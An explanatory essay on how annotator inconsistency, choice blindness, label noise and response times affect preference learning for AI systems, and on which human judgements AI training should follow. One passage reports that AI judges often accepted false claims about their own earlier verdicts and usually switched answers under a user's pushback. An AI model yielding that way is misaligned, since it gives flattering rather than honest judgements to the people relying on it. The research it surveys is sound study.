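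Randomising the layout turns some biases into noise. If a participant slightly favours whichever patient is on the left, shuffling the patients' positions will make her answers look less consistent, but the effect will average out. Always putting the same patient on the left would make her look more consistent but leave the bias in the data, so higher consistency can be a sign of worse data.

### Choice blindness

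People may also fail to recognise their own choices. The preprint *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested this with 50 online workers, who each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After half of the comparisons, a new page showed the answer the worker had chosen and asked why it was better. But four times per worker, the page secretly showed the answer they had rejected.

Participants pointed out the swap in only 18 of 200 cases. One person had chosen an answer that traced Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page instead showed an answer in which Lucifer was itself a planet, and the participant praised that answer's accuracy.

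People who miss a swap haven't necessarily changed their minds. In 34.5% of cases, the reasons people gave matched the answer they had originally chosen, which suggests that they remembered something about it. In 21%, the reasons clearly drew on the answer that had been swapped in. Most of the rest were too vague to match to either answer. AI raters did most of the sorting, though Wu reports that someone checked all of it by hand.

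Ordinary RLHF records each choice when a person makes it, and nobody swaps it afterwards, so the result also doesn't mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong. The result is more worrying for methods that ask people to review or explain earlier choices, because annotators could approve a mistaken record and give convincing reasons for it. Wu also cites earlier experiments in which such swaps altered people's later choices, so the review could change annotators' views.

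Fifty people is a small sample, and most of the texts weren't about moral questions. People may pay more attention when their own moral views are at stake. In an earlier experiment on moral attitudes, which Wu cites, participants did much better than 9%, but they still noticed only between a third and a half of the swaps.

### Wrong labels on clear and close pairs

To find out how much wrong labels matter, Wu swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on some of the roughly 160,000 comparisons in a public Anthropic dataset. Wu then trained two small reward models on the altered data, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters.

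Developers usually check a reward model by its accuracy, which is how often it gives the preferred answer the higher score on comparisons it hasn't seen. Swapping 10% of the labels at random lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and swapping 30% lowered it by 4.5. But the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers shrank much faster, halving when about 16% of labels were wrong for the smaller model and about 33% for the larger one.

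The Bradley–Terry formula explains much of this. If 90% of annotators prefer answer A, its fitted advantage is 2.2. After 20% of the labels are randomly swapped, only 74% seem to prefer A, and its advantage falls to about 1.0. A still scores higher, so a test of which answer scores higher hardly changes. Developers can partly compensate for the smaller gaps by weakening the penalty that keeps the system close to its starting point, so this damage is fairly mild.

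When Wu swapped half the labels, they no longer contained any information. Using the reward model to pick the best of up to 64 answers then worked no better than picking at random. But the reward model's score for the chosen answer kept rising as the number of answers grew, so developers who watched only that score would have believed they were making progress.

Wu also swapped the labels on a chosen 30% of pairs. Swapping them on the pairs with the clearest differences preserved most of the signal, while swapping them on the closest pairs removed nearly all of it. Compared with a model trained on the original labels, the smaller reward model ranked 23% of test pairs differently when the clearest pairs were swapped and 40% when the closest were.

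Wu's result could point to a serious problem for moral feedback, because the kidney participants contradicted themselves most often on close pairs. But Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, whereas an annotator torn between two answers will pick each about half the time, which makes the labels uninformative instead of consistently wrong. So the experiment is a better model of a bias that everyone shares on close questions than of ordinary indecision.

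Wu's result is also a little surprising because, judging by the Bradley–Terry penalty alone, reversing the clear pairs should have done more harm. Under this penalty, a wrong label shifts the scores more when it contradicts a clear difference. The shift is proportional to 0.95 if the right answer leads by 3 points, and to 0.5 if the scores are equal. The finding comes from one dataset and two reward models, so it needs repeating before anyone bases a policy on it.

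Using AI judges instead of people doesn't easily solve this problem. Wu had fifteen language models from 2024 and 2025 choose between answers, then told each one, as if in passing, that it had preferred the other answer. Nine models accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six accepted it in 4% to 33%. The models had an advantage over the human participants because their original choice and reasons were still in the conversation. When Wu asked for only a choice at the start, without reasons, one model's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, although six models still almost always noticed that the claim was false.

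Open disagreement had a much larger effect. When Wu described the original choice correctly but said the other answer was much better and asked the model to reconsider, the typical model switched to it 91% of the time. An AI judge that reads each pair once doesn't face that pressure, but one that discusses its verdicts with people would face it constantly.

### Letting people say they can't decide

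Repeating questions is the obvious first step, and it is more useful if some repeats come soon and others come later. *Testing the Generalizability of the Priority Heuristic to Two-Stage Decision Making Tasks* applies the true-and-error model to gambles. The model assumes that a person's true preference stays the same for a short period and that her errors are independent. If she errs with probability e, her two answers to the same question in one session will differ with probability 2e(1 − e).

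If 9.5% of answers differ within a session, the implied error rate is 5%. If 20% also differ between sessions a week apart, errors at that rate can't explain all the differences, and about 13% of the true preferences must have changed. Keswani and colleagues' pairs appeared twice in each session, so their data could support this test, but their stability score combines repeats within and between sessions. The method can't detect change in someone who answers at random, because her error rate is 50% whether or not her preferences have changed.

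The size of these differences depends heavily on the task. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated pairs of AI responses on a five-point scale for form, for meaning and overall. When they saw a pair again in reverse order, their ratings changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average. Preferences seem to be less stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared chatbot answers twice, three days apart, and preferred the same one 68% of the time. The rate was 59% for answers they had first called only slightly better. Ghafouri and colleagues found in PRISM and PluriHarms that inconsistency isn't confined to a few unreliable annotators.

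*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* therefore kept only the strong preferences for its tests. This gives cleaner data, but Boerstler and colleagues point out that close cases are the most informative about where a person's judgement switches from one option to the other. A dataset without them might teach a system that a young patient should come before an old one, but not how many years of waiting should reverse that order.

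A better solution may be to let people say that they can't decide. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, in *Indecision Modeling* (2020), gave people the option of flipping a coin between two kidney patients, and modelled indecision in its own right. In the example of the dying father, the 54 people with no view could have said so, and the developers would have seen 46 firm votes for telling him instead of 73 apparent ones. But people may also say they can't decide because they want to avoid responsibility or lack information. "These patients have an equal claim" and "I need to know more" should probably be separate answers, since more information would help only with the second.

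Other methods change how a system learns from conflicting answers. Keswani and colleagues describe some that give recent choices more weight, which suits people whose views have developed, and others that make training robust to wrong labels, which suits random error. Using the wrong method could make the system worse. For example, if an annotator's later answers are simpler because she is tired, giving them more weight trains the system to copy the effects of her fatigue. Deciding which of two conflicting answers should count is also partly an ethical question.

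Keswani and colleagues conclude that developers can't tell from choices alone why people change, and need to collect reasons as well. That seems right, but Wu's participants gave fluent reasons for choices they hadn't made. Reasons would be more trustworthy if people gave them before choosing, or if developers checked whether the reasons predicted people's answers to new cases.

### A judge who is still learning

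A more ambitious idea is to model a person who doesn't yet know her own values. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries many kinds of film before discovering that she likes thrillers best. A system that treated her early choices as settled preferences would recommend the wrong films.

One version of their model keeps the Boltzmann formula but replaces her true values with her current estimate of them:

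Pₜ(a) ∝ exp(β R̂ₜ(a))

Pₜ(a) is the probability that she picks option a on occasion t, and R̂ₜ(a) is how good she thinks it is at the time. The model assumes that the average error in her estimates shrinks towards zero. Her early choices then matter less and less, and an observer who knows β can recover her values by counting how often she picks each option.

Suppose A is 2 points better than B, β is 1, and she thinks they are equal for her first 100 choices. After 200 choices, she will have picked A about 69% of the time, which implies an advantage of 0.8 points. After 1,000, she will have picked it about 84% of the time, which implies 1.7. The estimate gets closer to 2 even if the system never identifies when she learned.

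Abdel Sadek and colleagues also consider a weaker assumption, that she eventually does almost as well as if she had picked the best option every time. An observer can then learn which option is best by predicting that she will repeat her last choice. But they prove that no method is guaranteed to recover how much better it is, because she may stop making the mistakes that would show it. A chatbot that learned from such a person could find out that she favours telling the dying father, but not how much distress would outweigh honesty for her.

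These are mathematical results, and the paper doesn't test them on people. They assume that the learner finds out how good each choice was after making it, which is their biggest limitation for moral judgement. Someone who watches a film knows whether she enjoyed it, but a participant in a kidney survey never meets the patients, so nothing in the survey corrects her estimates. If she stopped considering the number of dependents because she was tired, a system built on this model would infer that she had learned it didn't matter.

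## Can values be separated from errors in judgement?

The tired kidney participant's choices alone don't show whether her values have changed or she is making mistakes, and this difficulty is general. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that no amount of observed behaviour can settle such questions without assumptions about how people err.

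### Many explanations for one refusal

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as two parts. A reward function R gives the value she places on each possible action in each situation. A planner p turns those values into behaviour, and includes all her good sense and all her biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with her behaviour π if p(R) = π, meaning that this planner, given these values, produces exactly her behaviour.

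The trouble is that any values at all fit any behaviour, given a suitable planner. Suppose a woman refuses to push the man off the footbridge. Here are four compatible pairs:

| What she values | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| The rule against killing, more than four extra lives | Sensibly |
| Saving as many lives as possible | With a strong bias towards doing nothing |
| Nothing | By a fixed habit of refusing |
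| Breaking the rule against killing | By always doing what she values least |

The last two are absurd, but sensible people could believe either of the first two. Which of those is true affects what a system should do for her. If it controlled a trapdoor on the bridge and had no reluctance to act, it should leave the man alone if she values the rule, and drop him if she values the lives.

Knowing how often she would push doesn't help us tell her values from her errors, because her choices reveal only a total, as in Crockett's account. A total of −1 could be +4 for the extra lives combined with either −5 for breaking the rule or a bias of −5 against acting.

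Asking about more cases helps up to a point. The CNI model's extra cases would show whether she was following the rule or avoiding action. But if she tended to avoid acting regardless of what the rule required, that could be a bias, or she could think it matters morally that she isn't the one who causes a death. Many philosophers defend that view, and no pattern of refusals shows whether she holds it.

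Armstrong and Mindermann assume the system can already predict what a person would do in every situation. Even then, it can be unable to identify what she wants. Without assumptions about the planner, the process that turns her values into actions, its mistakes can also be very serious, because whatever the system does, her behaviour is compatible with some values by which its loss is at least half the largest possible.

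### Why the simplest explanation is wrong

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann consider pairs made up of a set of values and a way of acting on them. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue that preferring simpler pairs favours the wrong ones.

In any compatible pair, applying the planner to the values gives the woman's behaviour, so no such pair can be much simpler than a description of that behaviour. But one pair is hardly more complicated than the description. Its values give one point to whatever she would do in each situation and nothing to anything else, and its planner picks the option with the highest score. This pair is close to the simplest possible, and it implies that she has never made a mistake.

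A realistic explanation has to include facts about each bias to separate its effects from what people value. In experiments on anchoring, for example, an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a person's social security number, changes how much they will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An explanation that included facts like this for every bias would probably be longer than the pair that treats every act as intended. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it would be longer but don't prove it, because nobody has a formal definition of a reasonable explanation.

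Simplicity also can't distinguish a reasonable pair from its mirror image, in which every value has the opposite sign and the planner seeks the lowest score. The Bradley–Terry formula has a small version of this problem because it depends on β(r(A) − r(B)), which stays the same if β and all the scores change sign. Developers avoid the mirror image by requiring β to be positive, which is a sensible assumption but not one they learned from the data.

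The argument applies to a learner that assumes nothing except simplicity, and developers don't need to build one. They can easily exclude the absurd pairs by hand. The serious problem is telling apart plausible rivals, such as a respect for rules and a bias towards inaction. Better prediction won't necessarily help, because a model could predict every annotator's answers without any part of it representing what they value.

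### Which wrong models are safe

Every model of people is somewhat wrong, so it would be useful to know which mistakes are harmless. When Hong and colleagues bounded the error in learned values, they assumed that a correct model would identify those values. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead ask exactly how a person can differ from the assumed model before a system with unlimited data draws the wrong conclusion.

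A system that models people as noisily rational can still find the best course of action when that model is inaccurate, as long as the person's best option is always her most likely choice and she has some chance of choosing each of the others. Suppose three answers are worth 1, 0.5 and 0 to an annotator, and she picks them 60%, 15% and 25% of the time. The system will identify the best answer, but it will rank the worst answer above the middle one, which matters if the best is unavailable.

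If the system needs to rank every course of action correctly, it can safely get only β wrong. If it assumes that people always choose perfectly, it can't safely get anything about how they choose wrong, even if it only needs to find the best option.

The noisy-rational model is therefore fairly safe to use for careless people, but not for people whose errors usually lead them to the wrong choice. In the earlier illustration, the hurried annotator chose the answer she would favour on reflection only 27% of the time, so she fails even the weaker condition. The woman on the footbridge fails it too, if she really values the lives and is biased towards doing nothing.

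A system must also be right about how much weight people give to future benefits. Suppose a woman would get 3 points of comfort today from a lie, or 5 points of trust next month from telling the truth, and she counts next month's benefits at half their value. She lies, because 2.5 is less than 3. A system that assumes she counts next month's benefits in full will infer that the trust is worth less than 3 points to her. It will then recommend lying even when both benefits would come today, in which case she would tell the truth.

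Skalse and Abate prove that almost any natural model loses the guarantee if its assumptions about this discounting, or about what people's actions lead to, are wrong. But the proof requires the system to find exactly the right behaviour, and they expect a slightly wrong discount to cause only slightly wrong behaviour.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, don't expect anyone to find a perfect model of how preferences produce behaviour, because a complete account would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science. Learning the model from data is also difficult. They report that researchers who tried to learn it separately from people's values met serious practical difficulties, while learning both together from one stream of behaviour runs into Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again.

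### Assumptions that could fill the gap

People constantly judge what others want and when others have made a mistake, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation. They call these assumptions normative because they concern which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

Developers could write down some of these assumptions, such as that people usually pursue what they value, that a choice is mistaken if it depends on the order of the options, or that regret is evidence of error. Given the last assumption, the system would treat the woman's refusal on the footbridge as a bias if she said that she froze and wishes she had pushed, and as a value if she said she would refuse again.

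But people do not always agree about what is rational. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another, people disagreed about which answer to a famous puzzle about gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Any list of normative assumptions will therefore favour some people's idea of a mistake over others'. It is still better to state the assumptions openly, since the noisy-rational model already makes the normative assumption that only random departures from a person's values are errors.

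A different proposal is that values are more orderly than they look. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, points out that people value many things because of what they lead to. He is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, because it would threaten other things that the cousin surely values. His formula for the value of an outcome o is

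V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

where r(o) is how much the person values o for itself, and Impact(o, xᵢ) is the difference she thinks o makes to the expected value of another outcome, xᵢ.

Suppose a daughter values honesty with her dying father at 1 for its own sake. She thinks that telling him about the business would raise the chance that he settles his affairs from 20% to 70%, which she values at 10, so this adds 5. She also thinks it would raise the chance that he dies in distress from 30% to 80%, which she values at −8, so this subtracts 4. Telling him is therefore worth 1 + 5 − 4 = 2 to her. If he had already settled his affairs, telling him would be worth 1 − 4 = −3. A system that had learned the reasons behind her first judgement could predict the second.

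This structure could also help explain the refusal on the footbridge. Someone who values the rule against killing should usually object when a stranger pushes the man. If the woman doesn't object, a bias towards inaction becomes a more likely explanation for her refusal, though she may only care about what she does herself.

But de Font-Reaulx's structure doesn't remove the need for normative assumptions. If every basic value changed sign, the values derived from them would too, and the system would be just as orderly, so one still has to assume that people pursue what they value. De Font-Reaulx also leaves open how to treat desires based on false beliefs, such as whether an AI should help someone smoke if they want to only because they think it is harmless. The proposal is untested, and it will help least with moral rules that people value only for their own sake.

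### What response times add

The remaining option is to collect information beyond people's choices. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and stays in with a very strong hand. If she wants money, she may have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. If she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him, she may have judged from his confidence that he has the one hand that beats hers. Staying in fits either of these opposite aims, but anyone who could see her calculation, and knew what its parts stood for, could tell which aim she had.

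Developers can't see an annotator's calculation, but they can measure how long it takes. The usual way to interpret response times is with the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists have long applied to choices between two options. In this model, a person gathers evidence about options A and B, and her running total starts at 0. The total changes at an average rate v, which equals the difference in utility between A and B, but it also fluctuates randomly. She chooses A if the total reaches +1/2 first and B if it reaches −1/2 first.

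If we ignore the times, the probability that she chooses A is 1/(1 + exp(−v)), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 1. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) gives this as one reason why the model interests economists, who use the same formula. Her average response time is

E[T] = tanh(v/2) / (2v)

or 1/4 when v is 0. The fluctuations average out to zero, so her average finishing point is v times her average time. If we record each A as +1/2 and each B as −1/2, this gives

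v = mean choice / mean time

The table shows what the model predicts if one unit of its time is 40 seconds.

| Advantage of A (v) | Chooses A | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10.0 seconds |
| 1 | 73% | 9.2 seconds |
| 4 | 98% | 4.8 seconds |
| 6 | 99.8% | 3.3 seconds |
| 8 | 99.97% | 2.5 seconds |

Response times are most useful when preferences are strong. A hundred response times would usually distinguish an advantage of 6 from one of 8, but a hundred choices almost never would, because the person would probably choose A every time in both cases. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, prove more generally that the error in the learned values grows exponentially with the size of the true values when only choices are used, but far more slowly with their method.

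They use times by training with the penalty

[Y − r₀(T − t) − r·t]²

Y is the choice, T is the observed time, t is the expected time for that question, r₀ is a rough first estimate of A's advantage, and r is the estimate being trained. The middle term corrects for unusually slow or quick answers. Because of it, small mistakes in t or r₀ have very little effect on r.

### A mild majority and a strong minority

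Response times could also help with a problem that can't be solved from choices alone. Suppose 70% of annotators slightly favour telling the dying father, with v = 1, and 30% are strongly against it, with v = −4. About 52% of their answers will favour telling him (0.7 × 73% + 0.3 × 2%), so a Bradley–Terry fit will rate telling him 0.07 higher than silence. But the average utility difference is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5, so on average people would be better off if the chatbot advised silence.

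The minority's stronger preference shows in their response times, which average 4.8 seconds, compared with 9.2 for the majority. If developers know which group each answer came from, they can divide each group's mean choice by its mean time. This gives 1 for the majority and −4 for the minority, and so the correct average of −0.5.

Dividing the whole crowd's mean choice by its mean time doesn't work. The result is +0.09, which is still in favour of telling him, because this calculation weights people by how long they take. Each member of the mild majority therefore counts almost twice as much as each member of the strong minority.

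Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, found a way to recover the average even if every answer comes from a different, anonymous person. They weight each answer according to how long it took, and prove that the average of the weighted answers is correct whatever the mix of preferences. In the example, an answer counts for 8 points if it takes 2 seconds, 3 points if it takes 4, about 0.65 if it takes 8, and about 0.03 if it takes 16.

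The formula gives quick answers so much weight that an accidental click after 0.8 seconds would count for 23 points. At companies that pay annotators by the task, it would also give the most influence to the people who rush.

The method assumes that everyone needs the same amount of evidence before answering. Someone who needs half as much would appear to have preferences twice as strong. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again, because the amount of evidence a person needs is part of the planner, not her values. Echenique and colleagues show how to estimate this amount from the quickest answers, but only if it is the same for everyone.

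Reading time causes another error. If the time for each answer in the example included 40 seconds of reading that nobody subtracted, the average calculated from the two groups would be about 0 instead of −0.5. Two long chatbot answers could easily take that long to read, and the time would vary from pair to pair.

### Results with real and simulated times

Echenique and colleagues tested their method on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller sum of money today and $10 later. They used up to 5,000 of these choices, without the names of the people who made them, to estimate how much the average person cared about the amount and the delay. They then scored how closely the direction of the estimate matched the correct one, with 1 as a perfect match. With choices alone, the score levelled off at about 0.993 to 0.994. Adding response times raised it to about 0.998, which reduced the angle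 between the two directions from about 6.5 degrees to 3.6.

The improvement is real but small, because choices alone were already very accurate. The researchers also had to calculate the "correct" answer by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices. The experiment therefore shows that times can replace knowledge of who gave each answer, but it doesn't show that the result matches what people truly value.

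In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) used response times to predict new people's choices from a few examples. Their data came from 42 people who chose between pairs of foods and received one food at random from the pair they chose. GPT-2, given 16 examples from a group of people it had not trained on, predicted 63.1% of choices correctly without response times and 70.5% with them. With four examples, the gain was much smaller (58.1% to 60.5%).

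Sun and colleagues' simulations showed larger gains in accuracy for unfamiliar people, from 69.4% to 87.5% with GPT-2, but accuracy fell slightly for people like those in the training data, from 92.5% to 90.5%. They also prove, for a simplified kind of language model, that choices alone can't be enough for a system like theirs to adapt to everyone. An ordinary statistical fit to enough varied choices would still recover one person's values, up to the usual scale, if she follows the Bradley–Terry formula.

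Annotators differ in speed for reasons unrelated to how much they care. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares times only within a group of similar answers, such as those from one annotator, so it doesn't have to assume that 5 seconds means the same thing for two people. It ranks each annotator's answers from quickest to slowest and learns larger differences in value for the quicker ones. In simulations, this method needed 61–83% as much data as the Bradley–Terry model to do equally well, and the benefit disappeared when the researchers shuffled the times.

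But those times were simulated, and the researchers' test with language models used agreement between annotators instead of times. Sawarni and colleagues also report better results from using times with choices than from choices alone, on simulated and partly simulated data that included preferences between images. None of these experiments tested moral judgements. Echenique and colleagues say that standard datasets for training language models don't yet record times, although recording them would cost almost nothing.

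### Two readings of a slow answer

All these methods treat a slow answer as a sign of a weak preference. Dual-process theory suggests that the person may instead have had a strong intuition and taken time to overrule it. The two interpretations can lead to opposite conclusions about what she values.

The drift-diffusion model can represent intuition as a head start. Suppose the woman on the footbridge begins about three-quarters of the way towards refusing, at −0.37 instead of 0, but the evidence she gathers favours pushing, with v = +1. She will push 27% of the time. So will a woman who begins at 0 and gathers evidence against pushing, with v = −1. A Bradley–Terry fit gives both a score of −1.

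Adding response times in the standard way makes the result worse for the woman with the head start. Her refusals are quick because she begins close to refusing, but the standard method counts quick refusals as evidence of a strong preference. Dividing her mean choice by her mean time gives about −1.7, while the true value of v is +1.

An experiment could tell the two women apart. Researchers would ask each person about the same kind of case many times, on different days and with the details changed so that she doesn't simply remember her answer. On randomly chosen occasions, they would ask her to be especially careful. If care doubles the amount of evidence she needs, the model predicts:

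| | No head start, v = −1 | Head start towards refusing, v = +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes when answering normally | 27% | 27% |
| Pushes when being careful | 12% | 73% |
| Average time to push, answering normally | 9.2 seconds | 12.3 seconds |
| Average time to refuse, answering normally | 9.2 seconds | 3.0 seconds |

More care makes a person give her usual answer more often if she has no head start toward either answer, but if she has one, more care can change which answer she usually gives. Response times also differ between the two cases, because a person with no head start should take equally long on average whichever answer she gives.

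The comparison has to be between answers from the same person. In the example of the mild majority and the strong minority, answers in favour of telling the father take 9.2 seconds on average and answers against take 6.5. A researcher who pooled different people's answers might conclude that the quick ones were intuitive and the slow ones reflective, although nobody in the example has a head start towards either answer.

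For the same reason, existing evidence doesn't settle the matter. In Boerstler and colleagues' kidney study, people took longer on one pair when they departed from their usual choice, which looks like a sign of overruled intuition. But people who were torn would have been slower and less consistent, so the averages could differ even if nobody had a head start. In Tinghög and colleagues' experiment, people with more time were less willing to push the man, as the model without a head start predicts. They were also less willing to flip the switch, which that model doesn't predict, because most hurried people had approved of flipping it. Each person in that experiment answered under only one of the two time conditions.

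The proposed experiment would need few answers to detect a head start as large as the one in the table. If the answers were independent, ten careful ones from one person would be enough to identify the right explanation at least 97% of the time.

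## Which human judgements should an AI system follow?

If careful testing showed that the woman on the footbridge does start out leaning towards refusing, developers would know more about how she reaches her verdict, but still not whether it is wrong. To call her refusal an error, they need a standard for the right answer, and no fact about her psychology supplies one.

Several standards can conflict. Suppose she would push the man after thinking it over, the company building the system wants it never to kill anyone, and 85% of the public would refuse to push. Her refusal is wrong by her considered view but right by the company's standard and the public's. Developers who treat hurried answers as noisy versions of careful ones have chosen considered views as the standard, usually without saying so.

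### Three roles for annotators

Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators, each of which implies a different standard of error. In the first, *extension*, annotators stand in for the designers, who don't have time to judge every case. An annotator errs when she departs from what the designers would have said, and they have no reason to defer to her when she does. In the second, *evidence*, annotators help the designers learn either a fact, such as whether a dose is safe, or what a community thinks, such as whether most people would find a joke offensive. In the third, *authority*, a group of annotators works like a small legislature. The designers have a reason to act on its decision because of who made it, even if they think it is mistaken.

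If 73 annotators in a hundred favour telling the dying father and 27 favour silence, the role determines what the 27 answers mean:

| Role | What the 27 answers are | What to train on |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Mistakes about what the designers want | The majority verdict, unless the designers overrule it |
| Evidence about a fact | Mistakes, if annotators are competent and judge independently | The majority verdict |
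| Evidence about a community | An accurate sign that about a quarter of people favour silence | The 73% share |
| Authority | Votes for the losing side | Whatever is fair, with majority rule as the usual starting point |

Treating disagreement as noise, or testing annotators against the designers' own answers, therefore makes sense only in the first two rows. Coyne's example of extension is InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, whose developers at OpenAI wrote in 2022 that "we are aligning to our preferences". They treated less than 75% agreement with their own labels as a reason to reject an annotator. Suppose one applicant shares the designers' values but makes mistakes on 20% of questions, while another makes no mistakes but sincerely disagrees with them on 30%. The rule keeps the first and rejects the second. That is the right result for extension, but for authority it would be like removing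 a voter because of her opinions.

Projects often mix the roles by accident. Coyne notes that OpenAI told annotators to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without saying by whose standard. One annotator might apply company policy, another her own conscience and a third what she thinks most people believe. Coyne suggests this may partly explain why annotators often disagree. If so, some of the apparent human error in a reward model's training data comes from the instructions. Mixing the roles can also mislead the public. If a company filters out people who disagree with it and then says it followed the people's judgement, it shifts the blame for a decision that was largely its own.

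Authority is the hardest role for annotators to fill. Coyne thinks that a lone annotator has no authority, and that a group can acquire it only if its members are a random or representative sample of the population and the designers agree to be bound by its judgements. Most groups of crowdworkers meet neither condition. The 500 participants in the moral graph study were a representative sample only of Americans.

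Majority rule is also easier to defend when people who lose one vote can expect to win others. Suppose a panel votes on ten questions and splits 73–27 every time. If the same 27 people dissent each time, they lose all ten votes. If a random 27 dissent each time, the chance that any given member loses all ten is about two in a million. The totals are the same in both cases, so developers who don't record who gave each answer can't tell whether the panel has a permanent minority.

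Coyne says developers' choice between the roles should depend mostly on what kind of standard governs the question being judged. Identifying that standard is "effectively a metaethical question", meaning one about the nature of morality itself. Annotators can give evidence about a medical fact or about their community's standards. If reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles the matter, annotators have nothing to give evidence about, so they can only extend the designers' views or exercise authority. Someone who believes there is a right answer about the dying father could treat annotators' judgements as evidence of it, but someone who doesn't would have to give annotators one of the other two roles.

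Coyne recommends a separate process for each kind of judgement, such as extension for a chatbot's tone and evidence for medical dosages. This would remove a lot of confusion, but a reply to the daughter involves several kinds of judgement, including what her father can still understand, how gently to speak, and whether he is owed the truth. Somebody has to weigh these against one another. Coyne proposes asking which role should settle the weighing too, which seems reasonable but raises the same problem again at a higher level.

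### Do quick intuitions deserve less trust?

Greene thinks psychology can at least show which judgements to trust less. He argues that automatic reactions work well where evolution, culture or personal experience has shaped them through trial and error. They have had no such training on unfamiliar problems and would get the answer right only by luck, so he thinks people should rely more on conscious reasoning in those cases. He also thinks automatic reactions produce characteristically deontological judgements, and he concludes that understanding moral psychology favours certain forms of consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their outcomes.

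The first half of this argument is plausible, and it matters for feedback on AI systems. Many people have had to decide how to break bad news to a parent, but nobody has much experience of deciding what thousands of copies of an AI agent should do when they find a restricted file open. Annotators' gut reactions to the question about AI agents therefore probably deserve less weight.

The second half of the argument depends on a link between the speed of a judgement and its type, but the experiments on haste and cognitive load barely support that link. Most people who end up with a utilitarian answer to a dilemma also gave it as their first reaction. If quick reactions to unfamiliar problems are suspect, those answers are suspect too, and the argument no longer favours outcomes over rules.

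It is also hard to say which problems are unfamiliar, and *Neurons and normativity* (Dale, 2020) criticises Greene's use of unfamiliarity. Hardly anyone has met a runaway trolley, but everyone knows what it is to push someone or be pushed, so whether the footbridge case is unfamiliar depends on how it is described. Brain scans can't show which description matters morally.

Familiarity with a kind of situation doesn't guarantee well-trained intuitions about it either. Children whose family punished them for questioning their elders would develop, by trial and error, a confident, well-practised intuition that doing so is wrong. To know whether experience has trained an intuition well, we need a view about what people should have learned from that experience.

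Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, had already posed a dilemma for earlier versions of Greene's case. If the argument is that deontological intuitions are emotional or evolved, that proves nothing by itself, because compassion is emotional and evolved too, and an emotional reaction can be correct. If the argument is that these intuitions respond to something morally irrelevant, such as whether a killer uses his own muscles, it depends on the judgement that muscle power is irrelevant. People make that judgement by thinking about ethics, so removing the neuroscience wouldn't weaken the argument. According to Königs (2018), Berker's point makes dual-process theory in general superfluous, not just the brain scans.

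Psychology is still useful even though Berker is right that a moral premise is always needed. People often don't know what their verdicts depend on. An annotator might say she opposes telling the father because of his health, when an experiment would show that her answer changes only with whether the daughter has to tell him face to face. She couldn't have discovered this by reflection, though the experiment needs no brain scanner or dual-process theory. Once she knows, she can decide whether having to tell him face to face should matter.

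Greene responded to Berker in *Notes on “The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience” by Selim Berker* (2010), which he labelled a work in progress, and Königs reports that Greene has since modified the argument several times. The version about unfamiliar problems does rely on psychology to identify which judgements are automatic, but the evidence is weakest on that point.

### Correcting feedback by principle

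If we can't use psychology to tell which judgements are mistaken, perhaps we can use moral principles. People often behave badly, and a system that copies them will too. For this reason, *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2018) distinguishes *mimetic* alignment, which imitates what people do, prefer or say they value, from *anchored* alignment, which ties a system's behaviour to things that are valuable in themselves, such as honesty or fairness. A mimetic system would be about as honest as the average person, while an anchored one would be honest except in recognised cases, such as when a gunman asks where your spouse is.

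Their main argument is that no "ought" follows from an "is". Even if few people tell the truth, it doesn't follow that lying is ethical, because a valid argument for a moral conclusion needs at least one moral premise. Annotators' answers are facts about annotators, so developers need a premise such as "machines ought to have our values" to conclude from them what a system should do.

Kim and colleagues accept that this premise would make the argument valid, but they reject it because most people cheat a little, and even humans don't want to have all the values they observe in other humans. This is a good objection to learning from behaviour, but it is weaker against RLHF, where people say which answer is better instead of showing how they live. Someone who pads her expenses may still mark down a chatbot that advises other people to do so.

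But sincere moral opinions can also be badly wrong. Kim and colleagues give the example of a Pennsylvania constitutional convention in the 1830s that voted 77 to 45 to deny Black men the vote. A Bradley–Terry model fit to those votes would give exclusion an advantage of about 0.5, and adding votes from similar delegates wouldn't have corrected it.

One of their anchors is a generalisation test. An action passes if the person could rationally believe that her reasons for it would still hold if everyone to whom they apply acted the same way. For example, a shoplifter might steal a watch because he wants one and can get away with it. If everyone with those reasons stole, shops would lock up their watches and he couldn't get away with it. One of his reasons would then be false, so the theft fails the test.

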